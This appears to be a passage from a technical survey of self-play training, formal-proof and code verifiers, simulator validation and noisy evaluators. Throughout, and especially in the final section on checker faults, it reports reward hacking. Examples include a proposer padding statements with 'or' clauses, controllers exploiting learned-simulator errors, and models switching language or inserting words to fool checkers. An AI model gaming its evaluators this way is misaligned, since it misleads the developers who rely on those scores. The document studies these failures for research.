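During a training run that generated 51.3 billion tokens, STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems. The previous best was 13.1%, from a method that also trained on its own successful proofs but didn't write new conjectures. The final STP model proved 65.0% of miniF2F-test, a set of problems mostly from school competitions, 23.9% of ProofNet, another test, and 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

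In these tests, a theorem counts as proved if any of 3,200 attempts succeeds. This is a fair measure of what the system can do, because Lean identifies the successful attempt without human help. But it is a poor measure of how reliable a single attempt is. A model that proves a theorem in one of every thousand attempts, on average, has a 96% chance of proving it at least once in 3,200.

STP's conjectures also became less varied. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), they tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems are diverse, and training can be unstable because the data keeps changing.

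### A Guide for the proposer

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a more specific failure in longer runs. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained extensively in Lean, and a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each problem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. The solver made eight attempts at every original and synthetic problem.

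When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer eventually began to write long statements whose conclusions were joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the original set, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long on average. One likely reason is that adding false alternatives to a true conclusion keeps the statement provable but makes it harder to see which alternative to prove. The solver had more problems to learn from, but they helped it less with the ones it was meant to solve.

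Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, to discourage such problems. The Guide is a copy of the original model that scores each synthetic problem for its clarity and relevance to the unsolved problem. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward. The difficulty reward is similar to Absolute Zero's, except that the easiest 30% of problems in each batch also earn nothing. For example, a problem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts would have a difficulty reward of 0.75. If the Guide scored it 0.5, the proposer would earn 0.375.

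The Guide's judgement comes partly from outside the model. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the generated problems and told the Guide to mark them down. They also trained it on 2,048 examples from another language model to give scores in the right format. After that, its weights stayed fixed, so the proposer's training couldn't change the standard for a good problem.

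Judging problems is a safer use for a language model than marking proofs. If the Guide rates the wrong kind of problem highly, the solver wastes time on it, but Lean still checks whether the proof is valid.

With the Guide, the proposer continued to write problems of normal length and form. To compare the runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of the original problems solved at least once during training, and projected where each run would level off:

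- The full system would reach 67.1%, which is 7% higher than training on the original problems alone.
- Without the Guide, it would reach 65.5%. The difference is worth about 50 problems and isn't much larger than the uncertainty of about 1.1% in the fitted curves, although the full system was ahead throughout the run.
- Without either the Guide or the unsolved problems in its prompt, the proposer produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training.

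Showing the proposer what the solver needs to learn therefore mattered more than judging the result. It gives the loop an external goal, which a reward for difficulty can't provide.

The 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one trained on the same problems and generated 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per problem. Lean checked the proofs in both cases, so the solutions are valid. The comparison shows what long training on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but doesn't show that the smaller model would do better on new ones.

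### AlphaProof's translated problems

Most of AlphaProof's problems originally come from people. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, writing many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million. AlphaProof is a borderline case of self-play because it learns from its own attempts at proofs, but another model supplies the statements.

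The translations are often wrong. On 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, an expert panel judged 60% of the translations correct. The rate was 81% for algebra but only 33% for combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

An incorrect translation can be almost as useful for training as a correct one. AlphaProof randomly tries either to prove or to disprove each statement, and Lean can check the result without the original problem. If the false statement about *n* − 1 appeared in the collection, AlphaProof could learn from disproving it with *n* = 0.

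Accurate translation matters more when people want the answer to the original problem. To improve the translator, Hubert and colleagues used problems that experts had already written in Lean. A version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove that the translator's statement was equivalent to the experts', and the translations it proved equivalent became new training examples. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a strong enough prover could pass an inaccurate but true translation by proving both statements separately. Limiting the prover's computation probably makes this less common.

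AlphaProof's main component is a 3-billion-parameter network. It trained first on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs, and then on its own proofs and disproofs. A program called the matchmaker chose which statements to attempt. It favoured new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, gave more computation to statements that earlier attempts had failed to resolve, and lowered the priority of those that seemed mastered or too hard. The matchmaker serves the same purpose as a difficulty reward, but it affects which problems are selected instead of how a model writes them.

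For especially hard problems, AlphaProof trains again during the test, using the original problem and hundreds of thousands of variations that Gemini writes, such as simpler cases or possible intermediate steps. Lean can check a proof without an answer key, so this training doesn't leak the answer.

Hubert and colleagues kept their test problems out of the main training. The table shows the share of these problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

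| Average computation per problem | miniF2F-test | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier result on the same Putnam problems was 5.3%, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The two systems differed in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of AlphaProof's success came from learning by trial and error. The steady rise in AlphaProof's test scores during its main training is better evidence of what that learning contributed. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 steps of search per problem, and earlier versions couldn't match that rate even with far more steps.

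At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two or three days of extra training on each. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, so it was up to people to make sure the formal statements matched the originals. For questions that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

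### Proofs about programs

Proof checkers can also catch rare bugs that unit tests miss. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses Verus, which checks Rust programs against a formal specification of the permitted inputs and the properties the output must have. If Verus accepts a program, that program meets the specification for every permitted input.

The specification can still omit something important. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The proposer writes the specifications, so it can make this kind of mistake.

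Verus also rejects some correct programs because it can't always complete the proof, so the solver learns only from accepted programs and receives no penalty for rejected ones. The proposer's weights stay fixed. It receives earlier specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, based on how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.

The system, PSV-Verus, is based on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. Its most widely quoted result, an improvement of up to 9.6 times in pass@1 (the average share of problems solved in one attempt), comes from MBPP, a collection of 78 programming tasks. PSV-Verus scored 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for a model that repeatedly trained on its own verified solutions but didn't write new problems.

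Both models used the MBPP specifications themselves as their starting problems, although neither saw human solutions. The comparison model was unusually weak, probably because it solved too few of the 78 tasks to have much to learn from. AlphaVerus, an earlier system that relied on worked examples in its prompt, solved 6.5% without any training on the tasks. Using it as the baseline would reduce the ratio to 5.7.

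The better test of general improvement starts from a different set of 274 problems, Dafny2Verus, and uses MBPP and a second benchmark, HumanEval, only for evaluation. The table shows pass@1 for the full system and for versions with one part removed.

| Version | Dafny2Verus (practice problems) | MBPP (held out) | HumanEval (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
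| Same example problems in every prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| No verification of solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| No new problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

On the held-out tests, writing new problems improved the results by factors of 2.3 and 1.5. These gains are much smaller than 9.6, but they are better evidence that the model learned something it could use elsewhere.

Almost all the benefit disappeared when the solver trained on every solution it wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it. On two of the three sets, this was worse than not writing new problems. Removing the difficulty labels had a much smaller effect. It lowered the average score by only 5.6%, and the change was statistically significant in six of nine comparisons, although *Propose, Solve, Verify* calls difficulty-aware proposal essential. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver succeeded on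 55% of attempts at supposedly easy problems and 36% of attempts at supposedly hard ones.

Checking the specifications before use saved computation but didn't improve the results. In Verus, no program can satisfy an invalid specification, so a bad task adds nothing to the training data. Pu and colleagues' Python loop had to filter its data because even a bad task came with a recorded answer.

### Where improvement slowed

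| System | Starting model | Where progress slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in the Coder series | The 3-billion model levelled off on tasks like those in training; the larger two were still improving after 200 steps |
| STP | Pretrained language model | In Bailey and colleagues' comparison, their own system overtook it after a million outputs |
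| Self-Guided Self-Play (Bailey and colleagues' system) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Projected limit of 67.1% of its training problems |
| AlphaProof | Its own 3-billion-parameter network | No clear limit, but ten times as much computation per problem added only 4.4 points on past IMO problems |
| PSV-Verus | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Still improving at 32,000 new problems per round |

All of these slowdowns can happen even when the checker works correctly. Bailey and colleagues found two other causes by changing one part of their system at a time. When they stopped training the proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer could write. This left fewer and fewer new problems suitable for training, and the loop became similar to practice on the original set.

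The other cause was that the solver became too predictable. With a common type of training algorithm, its attempts at a problem became so alike that they usually all succeeded or all failed. Because the proposer's reward is zero in both cases, the proposer stopped learning, and the full system did no better than the same algorithm without self-play. A different algorithm, which trained only on correct proofs of problems the solver solved at most half the time, kept the attempts varied enough for both roles to improve.

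PSV-Verus shows that fresh feedback can matter as much as the number of problems. With 1,000 new problems in total, it solved 21.0% of Dafny2Verus when it wrote them all at once, and 42.3% when it wrote 200 at a time and retrained after each batch. More problems also helped, but with diminishing returns. When the system practised directly on MBPP, increasing the number of problems per round from 1,000 to 32,000 raised its score from 22.3% to 44.3%, or about 4 points for each doubling.

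Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that formal proof makes the proposer's job unusually simple. The proposer only has to write a statement, because Lean can check any proof of it. For ordinary coding problems, the proposer would also have to write the tests, which could contain its mistakes. To train a robot, it would have to supply a goal, a way to score the result and a simulated world to practise in.

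## How is a simulator checked against the real task?

A chess program can practise in code that applies the rules of chess, so its simulator is the task itself. A simulated robot arm only approximates a real one, because its programmers have to estimate friction and motor strength and leave out whatever is too complicated to compute. A simulator for an online game can reproduce the rules exactly, but its developers still have to guess how human opponents will play.

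### Real and simulated performance

*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) uses *J* for a policy's real performance and *Ĵ* for its performance in simulation. For a robot, *J* might be the success rate in real attempts and *Ĵ* the success rate in simulated ones. Training optimizes *Ĵ* because measuring *J* takes slow and costly trials.

Some simulator errors do little harm. If a simulator scores every policy 10 points too low, any change that raises *Ĵ* raises *J* by the same amount. Errors are more dangerous when their size depends on what the policy does. Suppose a robot has an ordinary way of picking up a cup that works 60% of the time, both in simulation and in reality. It also has a trick that works 95% of the time in simulation, where the gripper sticks to surfaces, but only 5% of the time in reality. If the policy uses the trick in a share *q* of its attempts, then

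`Ĵ = 0.60 + 0.35q`

`J = 0.60 − 0.55q`

Before training, the policy might use the trick once in 100 attempts. *Ĵ* and *J* then differ by less than one percentage point, and a developer who compared them would conclude the simulator was accurate. But training makes the policy use the trick more often, and by the time it always does, *Ĵ* has risen to 95% and *J* has fallen to 5%. Because of this proxy drift, developers have to recheck a simulator as the policy changes.

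### Training inside a dream

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration of the problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate part of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They compressed each frame into 64 numbers and trained the network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside these predictions, which they called a dream.

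In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which works in Doom. The network had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in the unfamiliar situations the controller's movements produced. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which made these errors easier to exploit.

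Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the dream less predictable. They varied its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each prediction, and trained a controller at each temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
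| *Random play* | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired regardless of what the controller did, so a nearly perfect score required no skill. The controller trained at that temperature did no better than random play in Doom. Raising the temperature lowered the dream score and raised the Doom score, until the dream became too difficult to learn from. Choosing the controller with the highest dream score would have meant choosing the one with the lowest Doom score in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the controllers in Doom.

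*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this story as a case of playing the model instead of the game. Robot developers now face the same problem when they train policies inside learned video simulators. *WoVR* (2026) explains that prediction errors build up over a long simulated attempt and can produce a success that would not have happened in reality. If each step had a 1% chance of a serious error, about 10% of 10-step attempts would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 100-step attempts. *WoVR* therefore starts some attempts close to the decisive moments, such as when the gripper touches an object. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a separate model to detect badly hallucinated parts of an attempt and penalises the policy for them. That model could also miss errors, so real trials are still necessary.

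### MuZero's real games

A learned simulator causes much less trouble if the reward comes from the real task. AlphaZero searches ahead by using the rules to work out the position after each move. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), searches without access to the rules. It uses a neural network that predicts only what it needs for planning: the immediate reward, the move to play next and the eventual result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go.

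Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller earned its reward inside a learned model of the game. MuZero also uses a learned model to choose a move, but then plays that move in the actual game. In board games, training compares its predictions with the final result. If the search finds a win that exists only in the model, MuZero will play for it, fail to get it, and learn from the result, so exploiting the error produces the data needed to correct it. The Doom model was not corrected this way because it learned only from random games recorded at the start.

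The correction was less direct in Atari games. These can last a long time, so MuZero's training combined the rewards from several real steps with the search's estimate of later rewards. Extra search also helped less than in Go, with little improvement beyond about 100 simulations per decision. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari games.

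MuZero needed 20 billion frames of real game play for its main Atari results. Collecting that much experience is practical for a video game running on a computer, but not for a robot that can break.

### Correlating simulated and real scores

Robotics researchers can usually afford real trials only as an occasional check on the simulator. One way to do this is to test several policies in both settings and calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, used the Pearson correlation for this purpose:

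`r = Σ(Ĵᵢ − mean Ĵ)(Jᵢ − mean J) / √(Σ(Ĵᵢ − mean Ĵ)² × Σ(Jᵢ − mean J)²)`

Each *i* is one policy. A value of 1 means that real scores rise linearly with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores predict real ones poorly.

Kadian and colleagues studied Habitat, a simulator in which a wheeled robot finds its way through rooms. They scanned a real room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, then ran nine policies through the same routes in the room and in its simulated copy, 810 runs in total. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, while success rates in the real room varied widely.

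Part of the explanation was a flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall, and Habitat measured the distance travelled as a straight line, even if that line passed through the wall. Policies learned to use these shortcuts, but the real robot had bump sensors that made it stop when it hit something.

Turning off sliding raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. One policy that relied on an ordinary camera scored 0.80 on this measure in simulation with sliding and 0.64 without it, compared with 0.61 on the real robot. The simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine with sliding.

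The improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and chose the one with the highest correlation for the same nine policies. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.844 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.4 to 0.97, even before allowing for how the settings were chosen. A fairer test would keep the chosen settings and try them on new policies in a different room.

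Still, simulation could save a lot of time. The real trials took 40.5 hours and needed a person to supervise them, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

### Recent tests with robot arms

Researchers have since applied the same test to policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot moved. The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks.

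The video simulator ranked the policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. The team also tested the strongest policy with a changed background, added distracting objects or an unfamiliar object to handle. Across these conditions, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, and unfamiliar objects were the hardest change both in simulation and in reality. The simulator also exposed dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one simulated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and the real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props.

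Each video lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether it showed a success. The simulator also made mistakes when the robot touched objects, especially small ones. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators by testing the same five policies in each, using 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The average correlation with real results was 0.402 for SIMPLER, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.785 for REALM. Briefly training the policies on REALM's scenes raised its correlation to 0.878, probably because some of their earlier failures came from unfamiliar graphics. Too much of this training can make the policies memorise fixed movements, which hides how well they generalise.

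An average can hide large differences between conditions. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording of the instructions changed, but when the lighting or image quality changed, its ranking had no correlation with the real one, and it placed the best policy on the real robot fourth. The real-robot rankings are also uncertain, because they use at most 45 attempts per policy, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

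Three other recent systems report higher correlations:

- *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a real scene in simulation. On two tasks, it reached correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 and ranked the policies correctly, although most simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. It compared only three policies, which a random ranking would put in the right order one time in six.
- *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned simulator to reproduce a leaderboard of eight policies tested on real robots. The correlation was 0.989, with a language model as the judge, and the simulation took about 100 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip.
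- *ProWorld* (2026) reached 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other learned simulators.

*ProWorld* also shows why a simulator needs examples of failure. A simulator trained mostly on successful movements may show a clumsy attempt succeeding. Without recordings of failed attempts, the paper's fitted results implied that a policy with a real success rate of 10% would score about 26% in simulation. Adding those recordings lowered this to about 19%.

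A high correlation shows that a simulator can be used to compare a particular set of policies, but not that a policy can be safely trained in it. The Gemini policies had learned from recordings of people operating robots, so they could not have adapted to Veo's mistakes. In the cup example, a simulator could rank dozens of such policies correctly, and a new policy trained in it could still learn to rely on the trick.

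### AutoTavern's simulator and opponents

Ma and Wang's preprint describes an attempt to keep checking a simulator while a policy trains in it. Their system, AutoTavern, plays Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game. Each turn, a player buys minions from a random selection and arranges them, and they then automatically fight another player's minions. Players finish the game in places from first to eighth, and *J* is the expected placement on the live ladder, where people play for ratings.

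Over 20 days, a group of language-model agents wrote a simulator called TavernGym and used it to train a separate neural network, TavernAgent, to play. A person set goals and settled ambiguous rules. All the results come from the developers' own account and cover one game under one version of its rules.

TavernGym includes all 978 cards, heroes and other game objects, and can play about 200 complete games per second on one processor core. By contrast, TavernAgent played 392 games on the live ladder in two weeks. Ma and Wang treat *Ĵ* as depending on the simulated rules, the simulated opponents and the exam that produces the score. An error in any of these can mislead training.

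The agents can look up or test the rules, but there is no definite answer for how human opponents play. TavernAgent trained against seven artificial opponents rather than by self-play. Each turn, an opponent received a set of minions from a library based on statistics from top human players. The agents then adjusted the libraries, turn by turn, to match the opponents TavernAgent had met on the ladder.

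To test this adjustment, Ma and Wang trained two copies of the same policy for the same amount of time, one against the original libraries and one against the adjusted ones. Each copy then played 24,576 exam games.

| Training opponents | First places, main exam | Top-four places, main exam | First places, harder exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original libraries | 20.9% | 86.8% | 10.3% |
| Adjusted libraries | 27.2% | 86.6% | 13.5% |

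Ma and Wang call this their largest single gain. The share of top-four finishes hardly changed, so the gain came mainly from turning good results into wins. Given the number of games, the difference between these two policies is unlikely to be due to chance. But the exam opponents, like the training opponents, were adjusted to live games. They came from separate libraries, so the policy couldn't memorise them, but it had practised against opponents of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows an increase in *Ĵ*. To measure the effect on *J*, Ma and Wang would have had to test both policies on the ladder.

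### Five gates and a live ladder

AutoTavern's agents share a written record of their findings. Before a change or a result can influence later work, it has to pass the relevant checks, which Ma and Wang call gates:

1. **Build:** New code must pass the full set of software tests.
2. **Contract:** A policy can run only with the version of the simulator it trained on.
3. **Comparison:** The agents compare policies only on the same version of the simulator, using several random seeds, which are the starting values for the simulator's random events.
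4. **Delivery:** A new policy must do well on seeds that played no part in its selection.
5. **Reality:** The policy plays on the live ladder, and the agents replay its games in the simulator to find differences.

The first four gates make *Ĵ* more reliable, but a policy could pass them all in a simulator with the wrong rules. Only the fifth gate compares the simulator with the real game.

The fourth gate is meant to prevent choosing a policy that was only lucky. In one case, the best of many saved policies appeared to improve by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points on the seeds used to choose it, but did 0.7 points worse on new seeds.

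Live games led to 184 fixes, most of which would have been needed even if the simulator had copied the rules perfectly. Only 46 concerned the rules or card data, while 73 corrected differences in how the simulator and the live-game software presented the same situation to the policy, 51 dealt with the software that operated the game, and 14 adjusted the opponents or exams.

One of those differences made TavernAgent sell all its minions in a single turn far more often in live games than in simulation. After the player chose a certain kind of card, one input had different values in the simulator and the live software, so the policy was responding to a situation that didn't exist. The agents then extended the second gate to compare the two sets of inputs bit by bit.

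### Errors that the exam missed

*Ĵ* and *J* conflicted most clearly for TA-10, the tenth version of the policy. Its first-place rate in the exam was 24.2%, nearly double its predecessor's 12.8%. But the ladder rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games.

In 18 of those games, the software connecting the policy to the live game also failed, for example by leaving a turn unfinished. The agents traced the fall to these failures and to weak play in the early and middle game, which the exam had not shown. They paused live testing and retrained the policy, and the next version began climbing again.

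The published records don't separate the two causes for TA-10 alone. For TA-8 to TA-10 together, the average placement was 4.22 over all 68 games and 3.57 over the 47 without failures. Software failures therefore account for much of the poor result. But 3.57 is still slightly worse than the 3.46 that TA-2 averaged in games without failures, although TA-2 had a lower rating and probably faced weaker opponents.

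Another error made a new search method look far better than it was. Before choosing a move, the method copied the current game and tried different continuations in the copies. It appeared to raise the first-place rate by 23.6 percentage points. The simulated rules were correct, but each copy included the state of the random-number generator, which determined the cards on offer and the outcomes of fights. The search was therefore using future results that no player of the live game could know. When the agents gave each copy new random numbers, the measured effect was −0.65 points, with an uncertainty of 1.14.

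Two errors can also cancel each other out, as they did at one stage when the exam's results matched those on the ladder. The exam's opponents were too strong late in the game, which lowered TavernAgent's score, while the simulator exaggerated how quickly TavernAgent's own minions grew, which raised it. After the agents corrected both errors, the exam's first-place rate rose to between 43% and 49%. Agreement between *Ĵ* and *J* for one policy is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because one error may affect a new policy more than the other does. Comparing the strength of each side turn by turn is a better check, since errors are less likely to cancel on every turn.

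### How well the final scores agree

The last five versions, TA-19 to TA-23, had an average placement of 2.37 in 46 live games without software failures, and finished first in 32.6% of them. Including games with failures, the average placement was 2.54 and the first-place rate was 30.4% over 56 games. In the main exam, TA-23 had an average placement of 2.33 and finished first in 41.5% of games. The placements are close, and the difference in first-place rates could be due to chance, because the standard error over 46 games is about 7 percentage points. The live games also include slightly earlier versions, so they don't test TA-23 exactly.

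Over the 392 recorded games, TavernAgent's rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007, and it later reached about 15,000. Ma and Wang also compare its last 20 entries on a public leaderboard tracker with the last 20 for each of the ten highest-rated players. TavernAgent had an estimated average placement of 1.60 and finished first in 80% of its entries, compared with 2.34 and 59% for the ten players together.

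The paper concludes that TavernAgent plays at the level of the server's best players. Its steady climb supports the claim that it is strong, but the comparison with the top ten is less certain. The tracker estimates placements from rating changes, and one entry can cover several games. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the strength of each player's opponents. TavernAgent was in the top 100 at the time, and a longer run against the highest-rated players would be a better test.

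## How wrong can an evaluator be before training goes astray?

A program or model that marks answers can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% on one set of mathematics problems and no false positives. A language model judging answers to the same problems had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

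The harm from an evaluator's mistakes depends on how often they occur and whether they are random or systematic. Errors are random if every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. They are systematic if those chances depend on something else, such as the answer's format or a particular word. Training can teach a learner to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

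### Youden's J

When errors are random, two numbers describe a checker completely. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's J is the difference between them:

`J = TPR − FPR`

A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. A right answer earns 0.9 points on average and a wrong one 0.3, a difference of 0.6 points, compared with a full point under a perfect checker. If a checker accepts 30% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, J is −0.2 and wrong answers earn more on average.

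J can be very different from accuracy. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero and the model can't learn from it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how random errors affect training algorithms that compare each answer with others to the same question. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, their simplest model gives

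`dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²`

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the direction of learning. Wrong answers become rarer when J is above zero and more common when it is below zero. At exactly zero, training has no consistent direction. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy on held-out problems also rose or fell according to the sign of J.

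In this theory, random errors with a positive J slow learning but don't change its final result. With the checker above and half of the answers wrong, *p* falls about 61% as fast as with a perfect checker. The delay grows later in training. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*², where *t* is training time. Reducing the error to a hundredth then takes about 100 times as long, compared with 10 times for a perfect checker. A run with a fixed budget can therefore end with lower accuracy, even if unlimited training would have eliminated the difference.

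The type of error also affects how fast the model learns. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. The formula suggests that false positives slow learning more when 80% of answers are wrong because there are more wrong answers to accept, which adds more variation to the rewards. Under those conditions, a checker that makes only false negatives would teach about 1.8 times as fast as one with the same J that makes only false positives.

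### Noisy labels on fixed tasks

Experiments on fixed sets of problems mostly support the idea that moderate random noise does little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they reversed the test results for all the model's attempts at it. A 15% chance of reversal corresponds to a J of 0.7.

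At 15% noise, the model's best single-attempt score on held-out problems was 81.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise. The average share of tests passed late in training was less than 1 percentage point lower than without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% noise that ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise, although J was still 0.2.

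Reversing every result for a problem is a relatively mild form of noise, because the rest of the batch can outweigh that problem's update. Reversing the results for individual programs changes which attempts look better than others. At a noise rate of 10%, reversing individual results lowered the best average test score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing every result for a problem lowered it only to 89.1%. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no problem was permanently misgraded.

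Other experiments made the errors permanent by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, most combinations of model and subject still performed close to normal when 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but a Llama model did worse in both subjects once half the labels were wrong.

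Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong labels of this kind lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Five alternative training algorithms did no better than the standard one. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of their supposedly wrong labels were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it failed. Experiments that don't check for this may have less noise than reported.

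How much evaluator error training can tolerate also depends on the model. In another study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

### Why self-play tolerates less

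Self-play is more fragile because bad tasks also affect what the proposer writes next. Pu and colleagues point out that their leaking gate let the Python loop collapse even though J was well above zero. A gate that admits every valid task and 40% of invalid ones has a J of 0.6, the same as the checker in the first example.

A simple calculation shows how contamination can grow without the gate getting worse:

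| Invalid tasks among those the proposer writes | Invalid tasks among those a 40% leak admits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 78% |

If the admitted tasks make the proposer write more invalid ones, the loop moves down the table while J stays at 0.6.

The comparison with Rad and colleagues' threshold is loose, because they studied errors in rewards for answers, while Pu and colleagues varied errors in a filter for tasks. The solver in the leaking loop also earned its reward through agreement, which is risky on its own. Pu and colleagues' experiment shows that a positive J doesn't make a self-play loop safe, but it doesn't establish what value of J would.

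### Errors the learner can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added specific faults to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained two small language models with each version and measured the models' real accuracy separately.

| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
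| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

J at the start of training doesn't predict these results. At first, the checker that rejected English answers rejected nearly everything, so its J was close to zero. But the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both could then earn rewards for correct arithmetic.

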